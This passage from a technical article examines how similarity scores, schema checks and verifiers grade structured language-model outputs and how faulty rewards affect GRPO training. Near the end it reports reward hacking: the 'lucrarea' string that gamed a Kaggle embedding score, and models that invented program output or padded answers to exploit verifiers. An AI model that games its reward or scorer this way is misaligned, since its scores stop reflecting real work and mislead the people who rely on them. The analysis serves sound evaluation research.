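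Identifiers cause a similar problem. An organisation chart may number each person and use those numbers to list who mentors whom. An output that numbers the same people differently is still correct if it uses the new numbers consistently. Drchal renumbered 100 such charts five times each without changing their meaning. A comparison of the literal numbers gave these correct outputs an average score of 0.738. The library gave all of them 1.00 because it first matches the output's numbers to those in the reference.

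Drchal then redirected some references to the wrong records in renumbered charts. The harmless renumbering had already lowered the literal comparison score by about a quarter, to 0.74, but eight wrong references lowered it only to 0.73. The library's own score reflected these errors, falling from 1.00 to 0.93, but a cut-off of 0.9 would still accept a chart with eight wrong references.

### Matching the items of a list

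Before a program can compare the fields of two lists of records, it has to decide which output record corresponds to which reference record. This is called array alignment. The simplest rule is to match records by position, but one missing record then misaligns all the later ones, as in the ten-row table.

*ExtractBench* uses a language model to match items in the reference list with items in the output list. The model returns the matched pairs and the unmatched items from each list, and a program then compares the fields of each pair. This handles reordering and differently worded names, which matters for items such as the clauses of a loan agreement. But the final score then depends on the judgment of the matching model, which can pair the wrong items.

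An exact algorithm avoids that uncertainty but can still make a misplacement look less serious. Suppose the two medication orders are records in a list, each with the fields `patient`, `drug` and `dose_mg`, and the output swaps the patients' names. If the program pairs records by patient, one field in three matches and the score is 0.33. The Hungarian algorithm pairs them by drug and dose instead, because two fields in three then match, and the score is 0.67. It always chooses the pairing with the highest total, so its score is never lower than the score from pairing by patient.

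Pairing by an identifying field is safer when the list has one. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) aligns the rows of answer tables this way and reports F1 scores for single fields and for complete rows. The best system reached 66.18% on fields but 43.37% on rows, so many correct values were in rows that contained an error. However, a misspelt identifier can leave an otherwise correct row without a match, so its other fields get no credit.

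Li and colleagues measure order separately. They take every pair of rows that appear in both tables and report the share of pairs in the right relative order. On one half of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.61% on order but only 23.30% on complete rows. A single combined score would hide that difference. But the order measure ignores missing rows, so an answer with only two of ten rows gets full marks for order if those two are in the right order.

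### Plans with more than one correct order

Plans are harder to grade because some steps must follow others while the rest can happen in any order. Suppose the reference plan is "check INR, confirm name, give dose". A nurse can do the first two steps in either order, but both must come before the dose.

Researchers score such sequences in several ways. *GRAFT* (2026), which trains models to plan sequences of tool calls, includes an F1 score over the set of tools, which ignores order. *What Happens When* (2025), a test of whether models can order events in videos, reports the share of positions that match and the LCS length divided by the length of the reference. *STEP* (2026), a planning system for robots that work with people, divides the LCS length by the length of the longer sequence. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based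 Reward Mechanism* (2025) mainly uses a strict rule for laboratory steps, which gives 1 if one sequence is identical to the other or a subsequence of it, and 0 otherwise.

The table applies these rules to five plans, treating each step as one unit:

| Output | Verdict | Unordered F1 | Same position | LCS ÷ reference | LCS ÷ longer | Strict subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm name, check INR, give dose | Right | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
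| Check INR, give dose, confirm name | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Wash hands, check INR, confirm name, give dose | Right | 0.86 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Give dose, check INR, confirm name, give dose | Wrong | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Confirm name, give dose | Wrong | 0.80 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The first two plans get the same score in every column, although only the second puts the patient at risk. Each differs from the reference by one swap of neighbouring steps, and none of these formulas distinguishes a harmless swap from a dangerous one. The third and fourth plans also score the same as each other on all four measures that use order, although one adds hand washing and the other gives an extra dose before the blood test. Unordered F1 gives the plan with the extra dose a higher score, because it counts each distinct step once and so doesn't penalise the repeated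 dose.

The strict rule accepts a plan that leaves out the blood test, since the remaining steps are in the right order. It would also accept a plan with only "give dose". The rule is therefore not a complete test of a procedure, but the protocol paper uses it as one part of a larger reward, and the other parts may penalise missing steps.

A reference list contains only one of the correct orders. *STEP* notes that correct sequences can have different LCS scores, so it also reports whether the robot could carry out the actions. Its program checks conditions such as an object's position and cuts the plan off at the first action that fails. A similar check that required a blood test and a confirmed name before the dose would accept both correct plans in the table and reject all three wrong ones.

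*GRAFT* uses a simpler measure, the share of pairs of neighbouring tool calls that a dependency graph allows. It can accept a correct plan that differs from the reference, but it covers only two steps at a time. If the graph allows the dose to follow the name check, "confirm name, give dose" gets full marks even though the blood test is missing.

### What a schema check can catch

A schema check needs no reference, so developers often run one on every output. It is good at detecting errors that change a record's form, but poor at detecting values that are merely in the wrong place.

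| Error | Result of a schema check |
|---|---|
| Comma missing between two fields | Caught, because the output doesn't parse |
| `patient` field missing | Caught if the schema requires the field |
| Text in `dose_mg` | Caught if the schema requires a number |
| Group written at the wrong level | Caught if the schema forbids unknown keys there |
| Patient and drug values swapped | Missed if both fields accept any text |
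| One record missing from a list | Missed unless the schema fixes the length |
| Two patients' orders exchanged | Missed |
| Dose given before the blood test | Missed if the steps are free text |

A stricter schema catches more errors. One with a list of permitted drug names would reject "Ana Ruiz" in the `drug` field. But both patients' orders contain permitted drugs and sensible doses, so no rule that checks one field at a time can detect the swap.

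*Right Values, Wrong Places* also tested using a grammar to constrain the model's output as it was generated. The grammar fixed the nesting, key names and identifier format, but left the model to choose where each record went. Requiring only valid JSON made little difference. With the full grammar, Ministral 3 8B went from solving none of the 24 tests on the second five-level hierarchy to solving all of them.

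Gemma 4 12B solved one of the 24 tests with the grammar and one without it. The grammar stopped the model from writing records outside the hierarchy, where it had put 504 records without the grammar. But in 23 tests the model ended its output early and left out one of the two top-level groups, and with it half the records. These outputs had the required shape, so a schema with the same rules would accept them. When the team also fixed the number of top-level groups, the model solved all 24 tests.

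The input records in this experiment were already in the order of the target hierarchy. No model put a record at another record's path, even without the grammar, so the experiment doesn't show that a grammar prevents this error. The grammar accepts any identifier in the right format, so it would accept an order for Ben Cole filed under Ana Ruiz. Detecting the mistake requires the source document or a reference that links each order to its patient.

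## How much does the choice of score change a benchmark result?

In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, the ranking of 21 models on text records changes with the score applied to the same outputs. GPT-5 ranks fourth by token F1 but sixteenth by the share of records that match the reference completely, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranks fourteenth by token F1 and fourth by complete matches.

### Seven measures of the same outputs

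The Structured Output Benchmark contains 5,000 text records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 image records from PDF pages and 115 audio records from meetings. The meeting transcripts are much longer than the passages, with an average of 7,373 tokens against 919. Singh and colleagues compute seven measures for each output:

| Measure | What it reports |
|---|---|
| JSON Pass Rate | Whether the output parses and fits the schema |
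| Path Recall | Share of the reference's paths that the output contains |
| Structure Coverage | F1 over the two sets of paths |
| Type Safety | Share of output values with the type the schema requires |
| Faithfulness | Token F1 at each path, averaged over the leaves |
| Value Accuracy | Share of leaves with exactly the right value |
| Perfect Response | Whether the whole record equals the reference, ignoring key order |

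The next table shows six models' results on the text records, with each model's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Model | Fits schema | Token F1 | Exact values | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% (1) | 88.7% (1) | 82.5% (3) | 48.6% (6) |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% (16) | 88.4% (2) | 83.0% (1) | 52.6% (1) |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% (4) | 87.8% (4) | 79.5% (13) | 41.2% (16) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.1% (18) | 85.1% (14) | 80.0% (10) | 50.1% (4) |
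| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 99.1% (2) | 83.5% (17) | 77.4% (16) | 41.6% (14) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.8% (21) | 75.2% (21) | 69.3% (21) | 37.6% (21) |

Singh and colleagues write that models above 97% schema compliance got 17% to 31% of leaf values wrong, but their results table shows 17% to 25% for those models. The 31% is the error rate of GPT-OSS 20B, which complied with the schema only 85.8% of the time.

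GPT-5 drops in the stricter rankings because more of its values share words with the reference without matching it exactly. Its token F1 is 8.3 points above its exact value accuracy, compared with 5.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Some of those values may be wrong, and others may be correct but worded differently. One of the benchmark's example records has a free-text field called `reasoning`, which a model could fill in correctly in many ways. Whole-record match therefore depends partly on whether the model uses the same wording as the reference.

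Neither token F1 nor exact match reliably separates wrong values from reworded ones. In one meeting record, the target market was "15 to 35 years" and a model wrote "25 to 35". In another, the deadline was "December 1st" and a model wrote "First of December". Exact match gives both answers zero, while token F1 gives the wrong age range a higher score (0.57) than the correct date (0.40).

### How failed outputs affect the ranking

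If an output fails the schema check, Singh and colleagues set its token F1 and exact value accuracy to zero. Dividing a model's average value accuracy by its schema pass rate gives its accuracy on the outputs that passed. On the image records, this removes the leader's advantage:

| Model | Fits schema | Exact values, all outputs | Exact values, passing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 68% |
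| GLM-4.7 | 84.9% | 57.5% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 55.9% | 71% |

Gemma 4 leads the published ranking by almost ten points, but only because its outputs fit the schema more often. The last column may overstate the other two models' performance if they failed the schema mainly on difficult records. Still, a schema failure may do less harm than a wrong value, because software can detect it and rerun the model.

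The same calculation helps interpret an experiment on the audio records in which the model's provider enforced the schema during generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and its value accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. Accuracy among passing outputs barely changed, from 27.6% to 28.2%, so nearly all of the gain in value accuracy came from fewer outputs failing and being scored as zero.

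The overall ranking averages all seven measures, four of which concern form. In the text results, each model's JSON Pass Rate equals its Type Safety score, so schema compliance in effect counts twice. GPT-5.4 ranks first overall with 0.870, ahead of GLM-4.7 with 0.861, although GLM-4.7 has the highest value accuracy and the most perfect records.

### From single fields to whole records

A high accuracy per field can still leave many records with an error. If a record has $n$ fields, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$ independently of the others, the probability that the whole record is right is

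$$P(\text{record correct})=p^n$$

With 20 fields and 98% accuracy, this gives $0.98^{20}\approx0.67$, so about a third of the records contain at least one error.

| Accuracy per field | 5 fields | 20 fields | 100 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Real errors aren't independent, so field accuracy alone doesn't determine how many records are entirely correct. With 20 fields per record and 98% field accuracy, records contain 0.4 errors on average. The share of entirely correct records can then be anywhere from 60%, if no record has more than one error, to 98%, if every record with an error is wrong in all 20 fields.

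In the Structured Output Benchmark, errors seem to cluster in the same records. On the text records, GLM-4.7 got 83.0% of values right and 52.6% of records fully right. If errors were independent, about 47% of records with four values would be fully right, and the share would be lower for records with more values. Half of the schemas have at least four properties, and many of these contain lists with several values.

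A company that wants to process invoices without human review needs to know how many records are entirely correct. If staff check every record, field accuracy gives a better idea of how many corrections they will have to make.

### Partial credit and fully correct documents

*LLMStructBench* reports both kinds of figure for 22 open models and GPT-4o. The test has 995 emails about support tickets, sick leave, project extensions, conference registrations and equipment loans. GPT-4o generated the JSON records and then wrote emails containing the same information, and the team checked the results by hand.

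The scoring program sorts errors into missing keys, missing values and wrong values. It divides wrong values into four types:

- a string that differs from the reference string;
- a value of the right type with different content, such as a quantity of 3 instead of 2;
- the right content stored as the wrong type, such as the text "42" instead of the number 42;
- a value whose type and content are both wrong.

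Strings can earn partial credit. Let $l$ be the edit distance between the output and the reference, adjusted for length. The credit is

$$C(l)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } l\le 0.1\\ 0.5\,(1-l) & \text{if } 0.1<l<2\\ -1 & \text{if } l\ge 2\end{cases}$$

The first line of this formula gives full credit to some wrong dates. Dates in the benchmark have ten characters, as in 05.10.2023. If a model writes 05.11.2023 instead, one of the ten characters is wrong, so $l$ is 0.1 and the date still gets full credit. But a correct number stored as text gets only 0.2, although many programs could easily convert it to a number.

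The field-level score combines an F1 for keys, with a weight of 0.25, and an F1 for values, with a weight of 0.75. The document score multiplies the share of fully correct records by one minus the share of outputs that failed altogether:

$$\mathrm{DOC}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{tests}}\left(1-\frac{\text{failed}}{\text{tests}}\right)$$

| Model | Field-level F1 | Document score |
|---|---|---|
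| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Across all 23 models, the field-level score ranges only from 0.89 to 0.96, while the document score ranges from 0.01 to 0.52. The contrast is clearest between the two Gemma models, one of which is 27 times smaller than the other. Their field-level scores are only seven points apart, but the larger model gets about half of the records fully right and the smaller one gets 98 of 995.

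Phi-3's results look more dramatic but are harder to interpret because many of its outputs didn't parse. These failures lower the document score twice, and the F1 of 0.95 apparently excludes them. The low document score therefore reflects invalid JSON more than wrong values.

The choice of score also affects which prompt looks best. The team compared a prompt containing the schema and an example with the same prompt plus enforcement of the schema during generation. Enforcement cut failed outputs across all models from 1,597 to 18, but fully correct records also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, and wrong values and extra keys rose from 14,171 to 20,652. A developer would therefore choose enforcement when counting valid outputs, but narrowly prefer the prompt without enforcement when counting correct records.

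### Do the scores agree with running code or with experts?

A similarity score for a computer program can be compared with what happens when the program runs. In 2021, OpenAI researchers compared BLEU scores for programs written by their Codex model with the results of unit tests, which run a program and check its answers. The BLEU scores of working and failing programs overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than working ones. A program can solve a problem without resembling the reference, and one wrong symbol can break a program that is almost identical to it.

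Many structured outputs can't be run, so researchers compare the scores with expert ratings instead. *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings* (Seibert, 2026) does this for domain models, which are diagrams of the things a software system deals with, their attributes and their relationships. A model of a medical laboratory might contain a patient, a test and the link between them.

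The data consisted of 39 diagrams generated by language models, each paired with an expert-written reference. In an earlier study, human raters had given each generated element full credit if it had the same meaning as something in the reference, half credit for a partial match and none otherwise. Seibert implemented five published similarity measures and calculated how strongly each correlated with these ratings:

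| Measure | Classes | Attributes | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that list mistakes | 0.37 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Graph edit distance | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Largest common subgraph | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Word meanings and structure | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Structure only | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The classes are the things the diagram represents, such as patients and tests. No measure agreed well with the experts on all three kinds of element. The subgraph measure had the highest correlation in the study, 0.65 for attributes, but almost no correlation for relationships.

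A score can also match the experts' average without ranking the diagrams as they do. For relationships, the subgraph measure had an average bias of 0.00, but its correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.05. The measure based on word meanings and structure overestimated relationship quality by about 0.27 on average, but its correlation was 0.42. This second measure would be more useful for choosing between diagrams, and a developer could remove most of the overestimate by subtracting a constant.

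Some of the mismatches arose because the mistake rules compared names. When a generated diagram merged "Person" into "Patient", the rules counted a class as missing, but the experts considered the design equivalent. The measure based on word meanings and structure counted a relationship as present whenever both of its classes had a match, even if the diagram didn't connect them, which explains much of its overestimate.

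This is a small study. If the 39 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.42 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.65 and −0.43 to 0.19 for the correlation of −0.13. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs share only eight reference diagrams. The negative correlation could easily be due to chance, although Seibert interprets it as a reversal of the experts' ranking. The study still gives good reason to check each kind of element separately, since one overall correlation would hide most of these differences.

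### How "lucrarea" raised a leaderboard score

In 2024, a contest on the data-science website Kaggle tested a cosine score against people trying to maximise it. Entrants received texts that Google's Gemma model had rewritten and had to guess the prompts. The scoring program embedded each guess and the true prompt with the encoder sentence-t5-base, then cubed their cosine similarity. Cubing reduces the scores of weak matches by a larger proportion than those of strong ones, without changing their order.

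Vague guesses scored surprisingly well. Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* gives scores for several guesses when the true prompt is "Convert this text into a sea shanty". "Make this text better" gets 0.62, while "Convert this text into rap format" gets only 0.59, even though it correctly identifies the task as changing the text's form. *Solution Summary*, by another entrant, reports that submitting one fixed sentence for every text scored 0.63 on the public leaderboard. An ensemble of fine-tuned language models, which based its guesses on the texts, scored 0.64. Appending the fixed sentence to the ensemble's guesses raised this to 0.66.

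A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose every prompt's embedding has length 1 and a component of size $a$ in a direction that all prompts share. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the remaining parts of the guess and the true prompt. Then

$$\cos = a^2+(1-a^2)\rho$$

If $a^2=0.7$ and the guess is poor, with $\rho=0.2$, the cosine is 0.76 and its cube is 0.44. A text whose embedding points entirely in the shared direction has a cosine of $a$, or 0.84, with every prompt, and the cube of that is 0.59. This text scores higher than the poor guess even though it contains no information about the particular prompt. With $a^2=0.7$, a specific guess scores higher than this text only if $\rho$ is above about 0.46.

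The winner found a way to move guesses in such a direction. The winner's post, quoted by payanotty (2024) in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, advised adding a string of unrelated words followed by many copies of "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work". This raised the score by up to 0.05. For comparison, *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports that a team in the top 3.4% finished 0.059 below the leader.

The trick relied on the marker that the encoder adds to the end of every text. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *StyleRec* that "lucrarea" has almost the same embedding as this marker. Because the encoder averages its token vectors, repeating the word moves the guess's embedding towards a component that every prompt's embedding shares. Typing the marker didn't work on the leaderboard, because the scoring program's version of the encoder treated it as ordinary text. According to payanotty,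 the winner therefore searched for another string with a similar embedding.

Yüksel, who finished eleventh among more than 2,000 competitors, found a similar weakness with a simple search. For each position in a ten-token text, the search tried every token and kept the one that gave the highest average similarity to a pool of prompts. The result, "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", scored higher on average than any natural-language prompt. Yüksel suggests adding a classifier that rejects text that isn't valid English. That would stop this string but not the fixed sentence, which is close to normal English.

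When Liu and colleagues built their own test of prompt recovery, they replaced the encoder with a larger one, E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct. This avoided the problem with "lucrarea", but wrong guesses could still score higher than acceptable ones. A guess of "a son's style" instead of "a mother's style" scored 0.95 on cubed cosine similarity and 0.89 on ROUGE-L. A request to make the text "more concise and formal", which they considered an acceptable description of a businessman's style, scored 0.85 and 0.11 on the same measures.

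The two scores also ranked the methods differently. Giving the Mistral 7B model three worked examples raised its average ROUGE-L from 14.3 to 20.0 but lowered its cubed cosine score from 76.7 to 73.9, both out of 100.

### What graded scores add

Strict scores can be too coarse to compare models on a hard task. Singh and colleagues tested 20 models on the meeting transcripts, and none matched the whole reference on more than 0.9% of records, or about one in 115. The models all look equally bad by whole-record match, but their token F1 ranges from 0.185 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.464 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

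Comparing each value exactly separates the models almost as well as a score that also gives credit for partly matching text. Value accuracy, the exact measure, ranges from 8.8% to 23.7% on the same records. The same seven models take the top seven places on both measures, and GPT-OSS 20B comes last on both. Most of the useful detail therefore comes from scoring each value separately, and partial credit adds little to the ranking.

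Separate counts of each error type can also help a developer decide what to fix. In *LLMStructBench*, 36.8% of the flawed outputs from the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model had a missing key and 76.7% had wrong values. For the largest model, the figures were 0.2% and 97.8%. Enforcing the schema could help the small model, but the large model rarely omits keys, so its developer would need to check the values against the source.

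## What does a model learn when the reward accepts wrong answers?

Suppose a model in GRPO training writes four versions of the warfarin record. Two name the wrong drug, one gives the dose before the blood test, and one is correct but lists its keys in reverse order. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.93, 0.93, 0.86 and 0.50, in that order, with a mean of 0.804 and a standard deviation of 0.178. The correct record's advantage is (0.50 − 0.804)/0.178, or −1.71, so the update makes the correct record less likely.

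The table shows the advantages of these four records under five rewards. The mixed reward is 60% token F1 and 40% ROUGE-L, as Hernandez and colleagues used.

| Output | Verdict | ROUGE-L | Token F1 | Mixed | Leaf by leaf | Correct 0/1 verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin changed to heparin | Wrong | +0.70 | −1.00 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Warfarin changed to aspirin | Wrong | +0.70 | −1.00 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.58 |
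| First two steps reversed | Wrong | +0.30 | +1.00 | +0.74 | −1.41 | −0.58 |
| Keys in reverse order | Right | −1.71 | +1.00 | −1.72 | +1.41 | +1.73 |

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so under ROUGE-L the wrong token "heparin" becomes more probable along with the correct tokens around it. Token F1 reinforces the correct record and the dangerous sequence of steps equally. Leaf-by-leaf scoring gives the correct record the highest score, but the two records with the wrong drug score exactly the group's mean, so the update neither reinforces nor penalizes them.

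This group is unfavourable to ROUGE-L. A correct record in the reference's key order would score 1.00, and a model would probably learn that order early in training. After that, ROUGE-L would more often rank correct records above wrong ones, though it could still penalise correct rewordings.

### Which errors in the reward matter?

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and removes the scale, so adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't affect training. A score that is too high by the same amount for every answer therefore does no harm in training, although it would mislead anyone who read it as accuracy. A score that ranks answers in the wrong order does harm training, and one that misjudges how much better one answer is than another can too.

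Suppose a group contains one record identical to the reference, two with the wrong drug and one with every value wrong. ROUGE-L ranks them correctly, with scores of 1.00, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.29. But the wrong-drug records score well above the mean of 0.79, so each gets an advantage of +0.49, not far below the correct record's +0.74. A correct verifier would give each wrong-drug record −0.58.

Spacing causes a different problem when nearly every answer is right. If three records match the reference and the fourth has the dose as 2.50, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if all its values were wrong.

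*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes training image generators on scores from learned models. With one scoring model, the reward kept rising while the pictures became badly oversaturated from about step 160. Quality fell earlier with this model than with another whose scores varied more within each group of pictures. This is consistent with quality falling sooner when scores vary less within a group, but two scoring models are too few to establish it.

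### Summarisers trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as a reward. They started with a neural network that had learned to predict reference summaries of news articles word by word. During reinforcement learning, the network wrote two summaries of each article, one by random sampling and one by always choosing the most probable word. The update made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score.

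Five people then rated each of 100 summaries from each model on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the ROUGE-L reward had the highest scores on both ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, but the lowest ratings from people. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One about a Formula 1 race ended with "Lewis Hamilton has" and "To lead 2,000 laps", yet it scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the word-prediction model's summary.

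The ROUGE-L formula helps explain the fragments. Suppose a summary has a score of $F$, and the model adds $t$ tokens, of which $k$ extend the longest common subsequence. The score rises whenever

$$\frac{k}{t}>\frac{F}{2}$$

At a score of 0.39, adding text raises the score if more than about one token in five extends the match, whether or not the text forms a sentence. The same inequality applies to records, so at a score of 0.90, adding text raises the score on average if more than 45% of it is expected to be right, even where a blank field would be safer than a guess.

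Adding word prediction to the ROUGE reward solved the readability problem, and ROUGE scores were still higher than with word prediction alone. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a model that learned to write critiques. Part of its reward came from how similar its critiques were to human-written ones, as judged by a language model. When the similarity score measured only recall, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell as its reward rose. With an F1 score instead, the model began repeating identical critiques after long training, so the team told the judge to check for repetition. The paper describes these problems in brief engineering notes,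 without figures.

Both cases involve free text. The experiments in the next four subsections use other faulty rewards, so applying their results to similarity scores requires inference.

### When do random errors only slow training?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a verifier that returns 1 or 0 and sometimes makes random mistakes. The verifier's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct answers it accepts. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The outcome depends on the difference:

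$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

A correct answer earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR, so correct answers lead by $J$ on average. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ can't change the sign of this lead. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of the theory

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

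When $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear during training. When it is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and when it is negative, wrong answers become dominant. The theory therefore predicts that random errors in the reward slow training but don't lower the final accuracy, as long as $J$ is positive. It assumes that the model gives a correct answer at least occasionally, because GRPO can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

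To test the theory, they trained a model with three billion parameters on Python problems and flipped the unit-test verdicts at random. Its accuracy was about 12.8% before training. After 1,410 steps it was:

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
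| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of each result matches the sign of $J$. But the runs with errors ended below the error-free run, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would have caught up.

At the same $J$ of 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones. The $\sigma$ term in the equation may explain why. When 87% of answers are wrong, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 for the verifier whose only errors are rejecting correct answers and 0.44 for the one whose only errors are accepting wrong answers. The first verifier should therefore improve the model more than twice as fast at that point.

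Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training could tolerate a lot of random noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with a fixed probability, inverted every test result for all the answers in a group. The average score was 0.890 without noise. It fell by less than one point at noise rates up to 20%, although the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. It fell by about two points at 30% and by much more at 40%.

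Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If each group is inverted with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1-2q)$ times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign if $q$ is below 0.5. This noise leaves the comparisons within most groups intact. Flipping the results of individual answers seemed to do more harm at the same rate of 10%, though those runs used only one or two random seeds.

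Replacing the unit tests with a language model that predicted their results also did more harm. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter judge. Each judge had only one training run, but the smaller one was clearly not good enough.

### Errors that repeat

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this theory's main assumption, that the probability of a verifier error may depend on whether the answer is correct but not on anything else in the question or answer. Under this assumption, the average reward is a linear function of the true reward, and GRPO's centring and scaling largely undo the distortion.

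Similarity scores don't satisfy this assumption. ROUGE-L gives the incorrect heparin record 0.93 every time, so the scoring error doesn't average out, and the model can learn to repeat the record's mistake.

Suppose a program accepts any warfarin record with a token F1 of 1, and a model writes the correct record 10% of the time, the record with reversed steps 20% of the time and other wrong records 70% of the time. The program accepts the correct record and the reversed one but rejects the rest. It therefore accepts 20/90, or 22%, of the wrong records, so $J$ is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. The rule for random errors predicts that the model will improve steadily.

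Training would remove the rejected records. If the two accepted records kept their proportions, the model would write the correct one a third of the time. The program would then accept every answer, and $J$ would be 0. The model could do even worse. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the most common of several equally rewarded answers eventually replaces the others, and here the most common is the record with the steps reversed.

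*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind. GRPO training on only 320 sampled answers raised the share of answers the verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same changes. The figures are consistent with a verifier that accepted every correct answer and, at first, about 56% of the wrong ones. If so, $J$ was about 0.44 when training began, well above the supposed danger threshold.

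### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compares random and systematic errors in one setting. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the team could always compute the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four answers per question. They then measured accuracy on 500 new questions:

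| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
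| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The team describes the effect of random errors as a delay. That description fits Qwen well, but OLMo ended 13.5 points below the error-free result when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting answers with the LaTeX marker did little lasting damage because the models learned to leave it out.

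When the reward accepted close answers, accuracy plateaued. The false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so in most groups every answer earned the same reward and the group produced no update. Accuracy didn't collapse, because a nearly correct sum still requires most of the right arithmetic.

Rewarding the word "python" caused a collapse in which the models wrote a short program and then invented its output, in one case giving −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637. When "Certainly" was rewarded, the models mostly put the word in front of ordinary arithmetic.

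The same three outcomes appeared in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo and in repeated runs with different random seeds. But an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which could already produce nearly correct answers, did worse with the numeric tolerances. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, where it plateaued. The cascade that Xin audited used the same 0.01% tolerance and accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000.

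Of these faulty verifiers, the ones with a numeric tolerance are most like a similarity score, because they give credit for being near the reference. But they give full credit to any answer within the tolerance, so the model earns no extra reward for moving from a close answer to an exact one. The same is true of a cosine similarity with a cut-off. ROUGE-L still scores the exact answer slightly higher, so improving on a close answer earns some reward. The plateau is therefore better evidence about cut-offs and tolerances than about graded scores.

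### Why didn't the initial error rate predict the result?

In one test, the verifier accepted only the half of the original interval above the true value, or only the half below it. This stricter verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training on it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. Unlike a symmetric interval, a one-sided interval gives the model a reason to prefer high answers or low ones, so it rewards a consistent bias.

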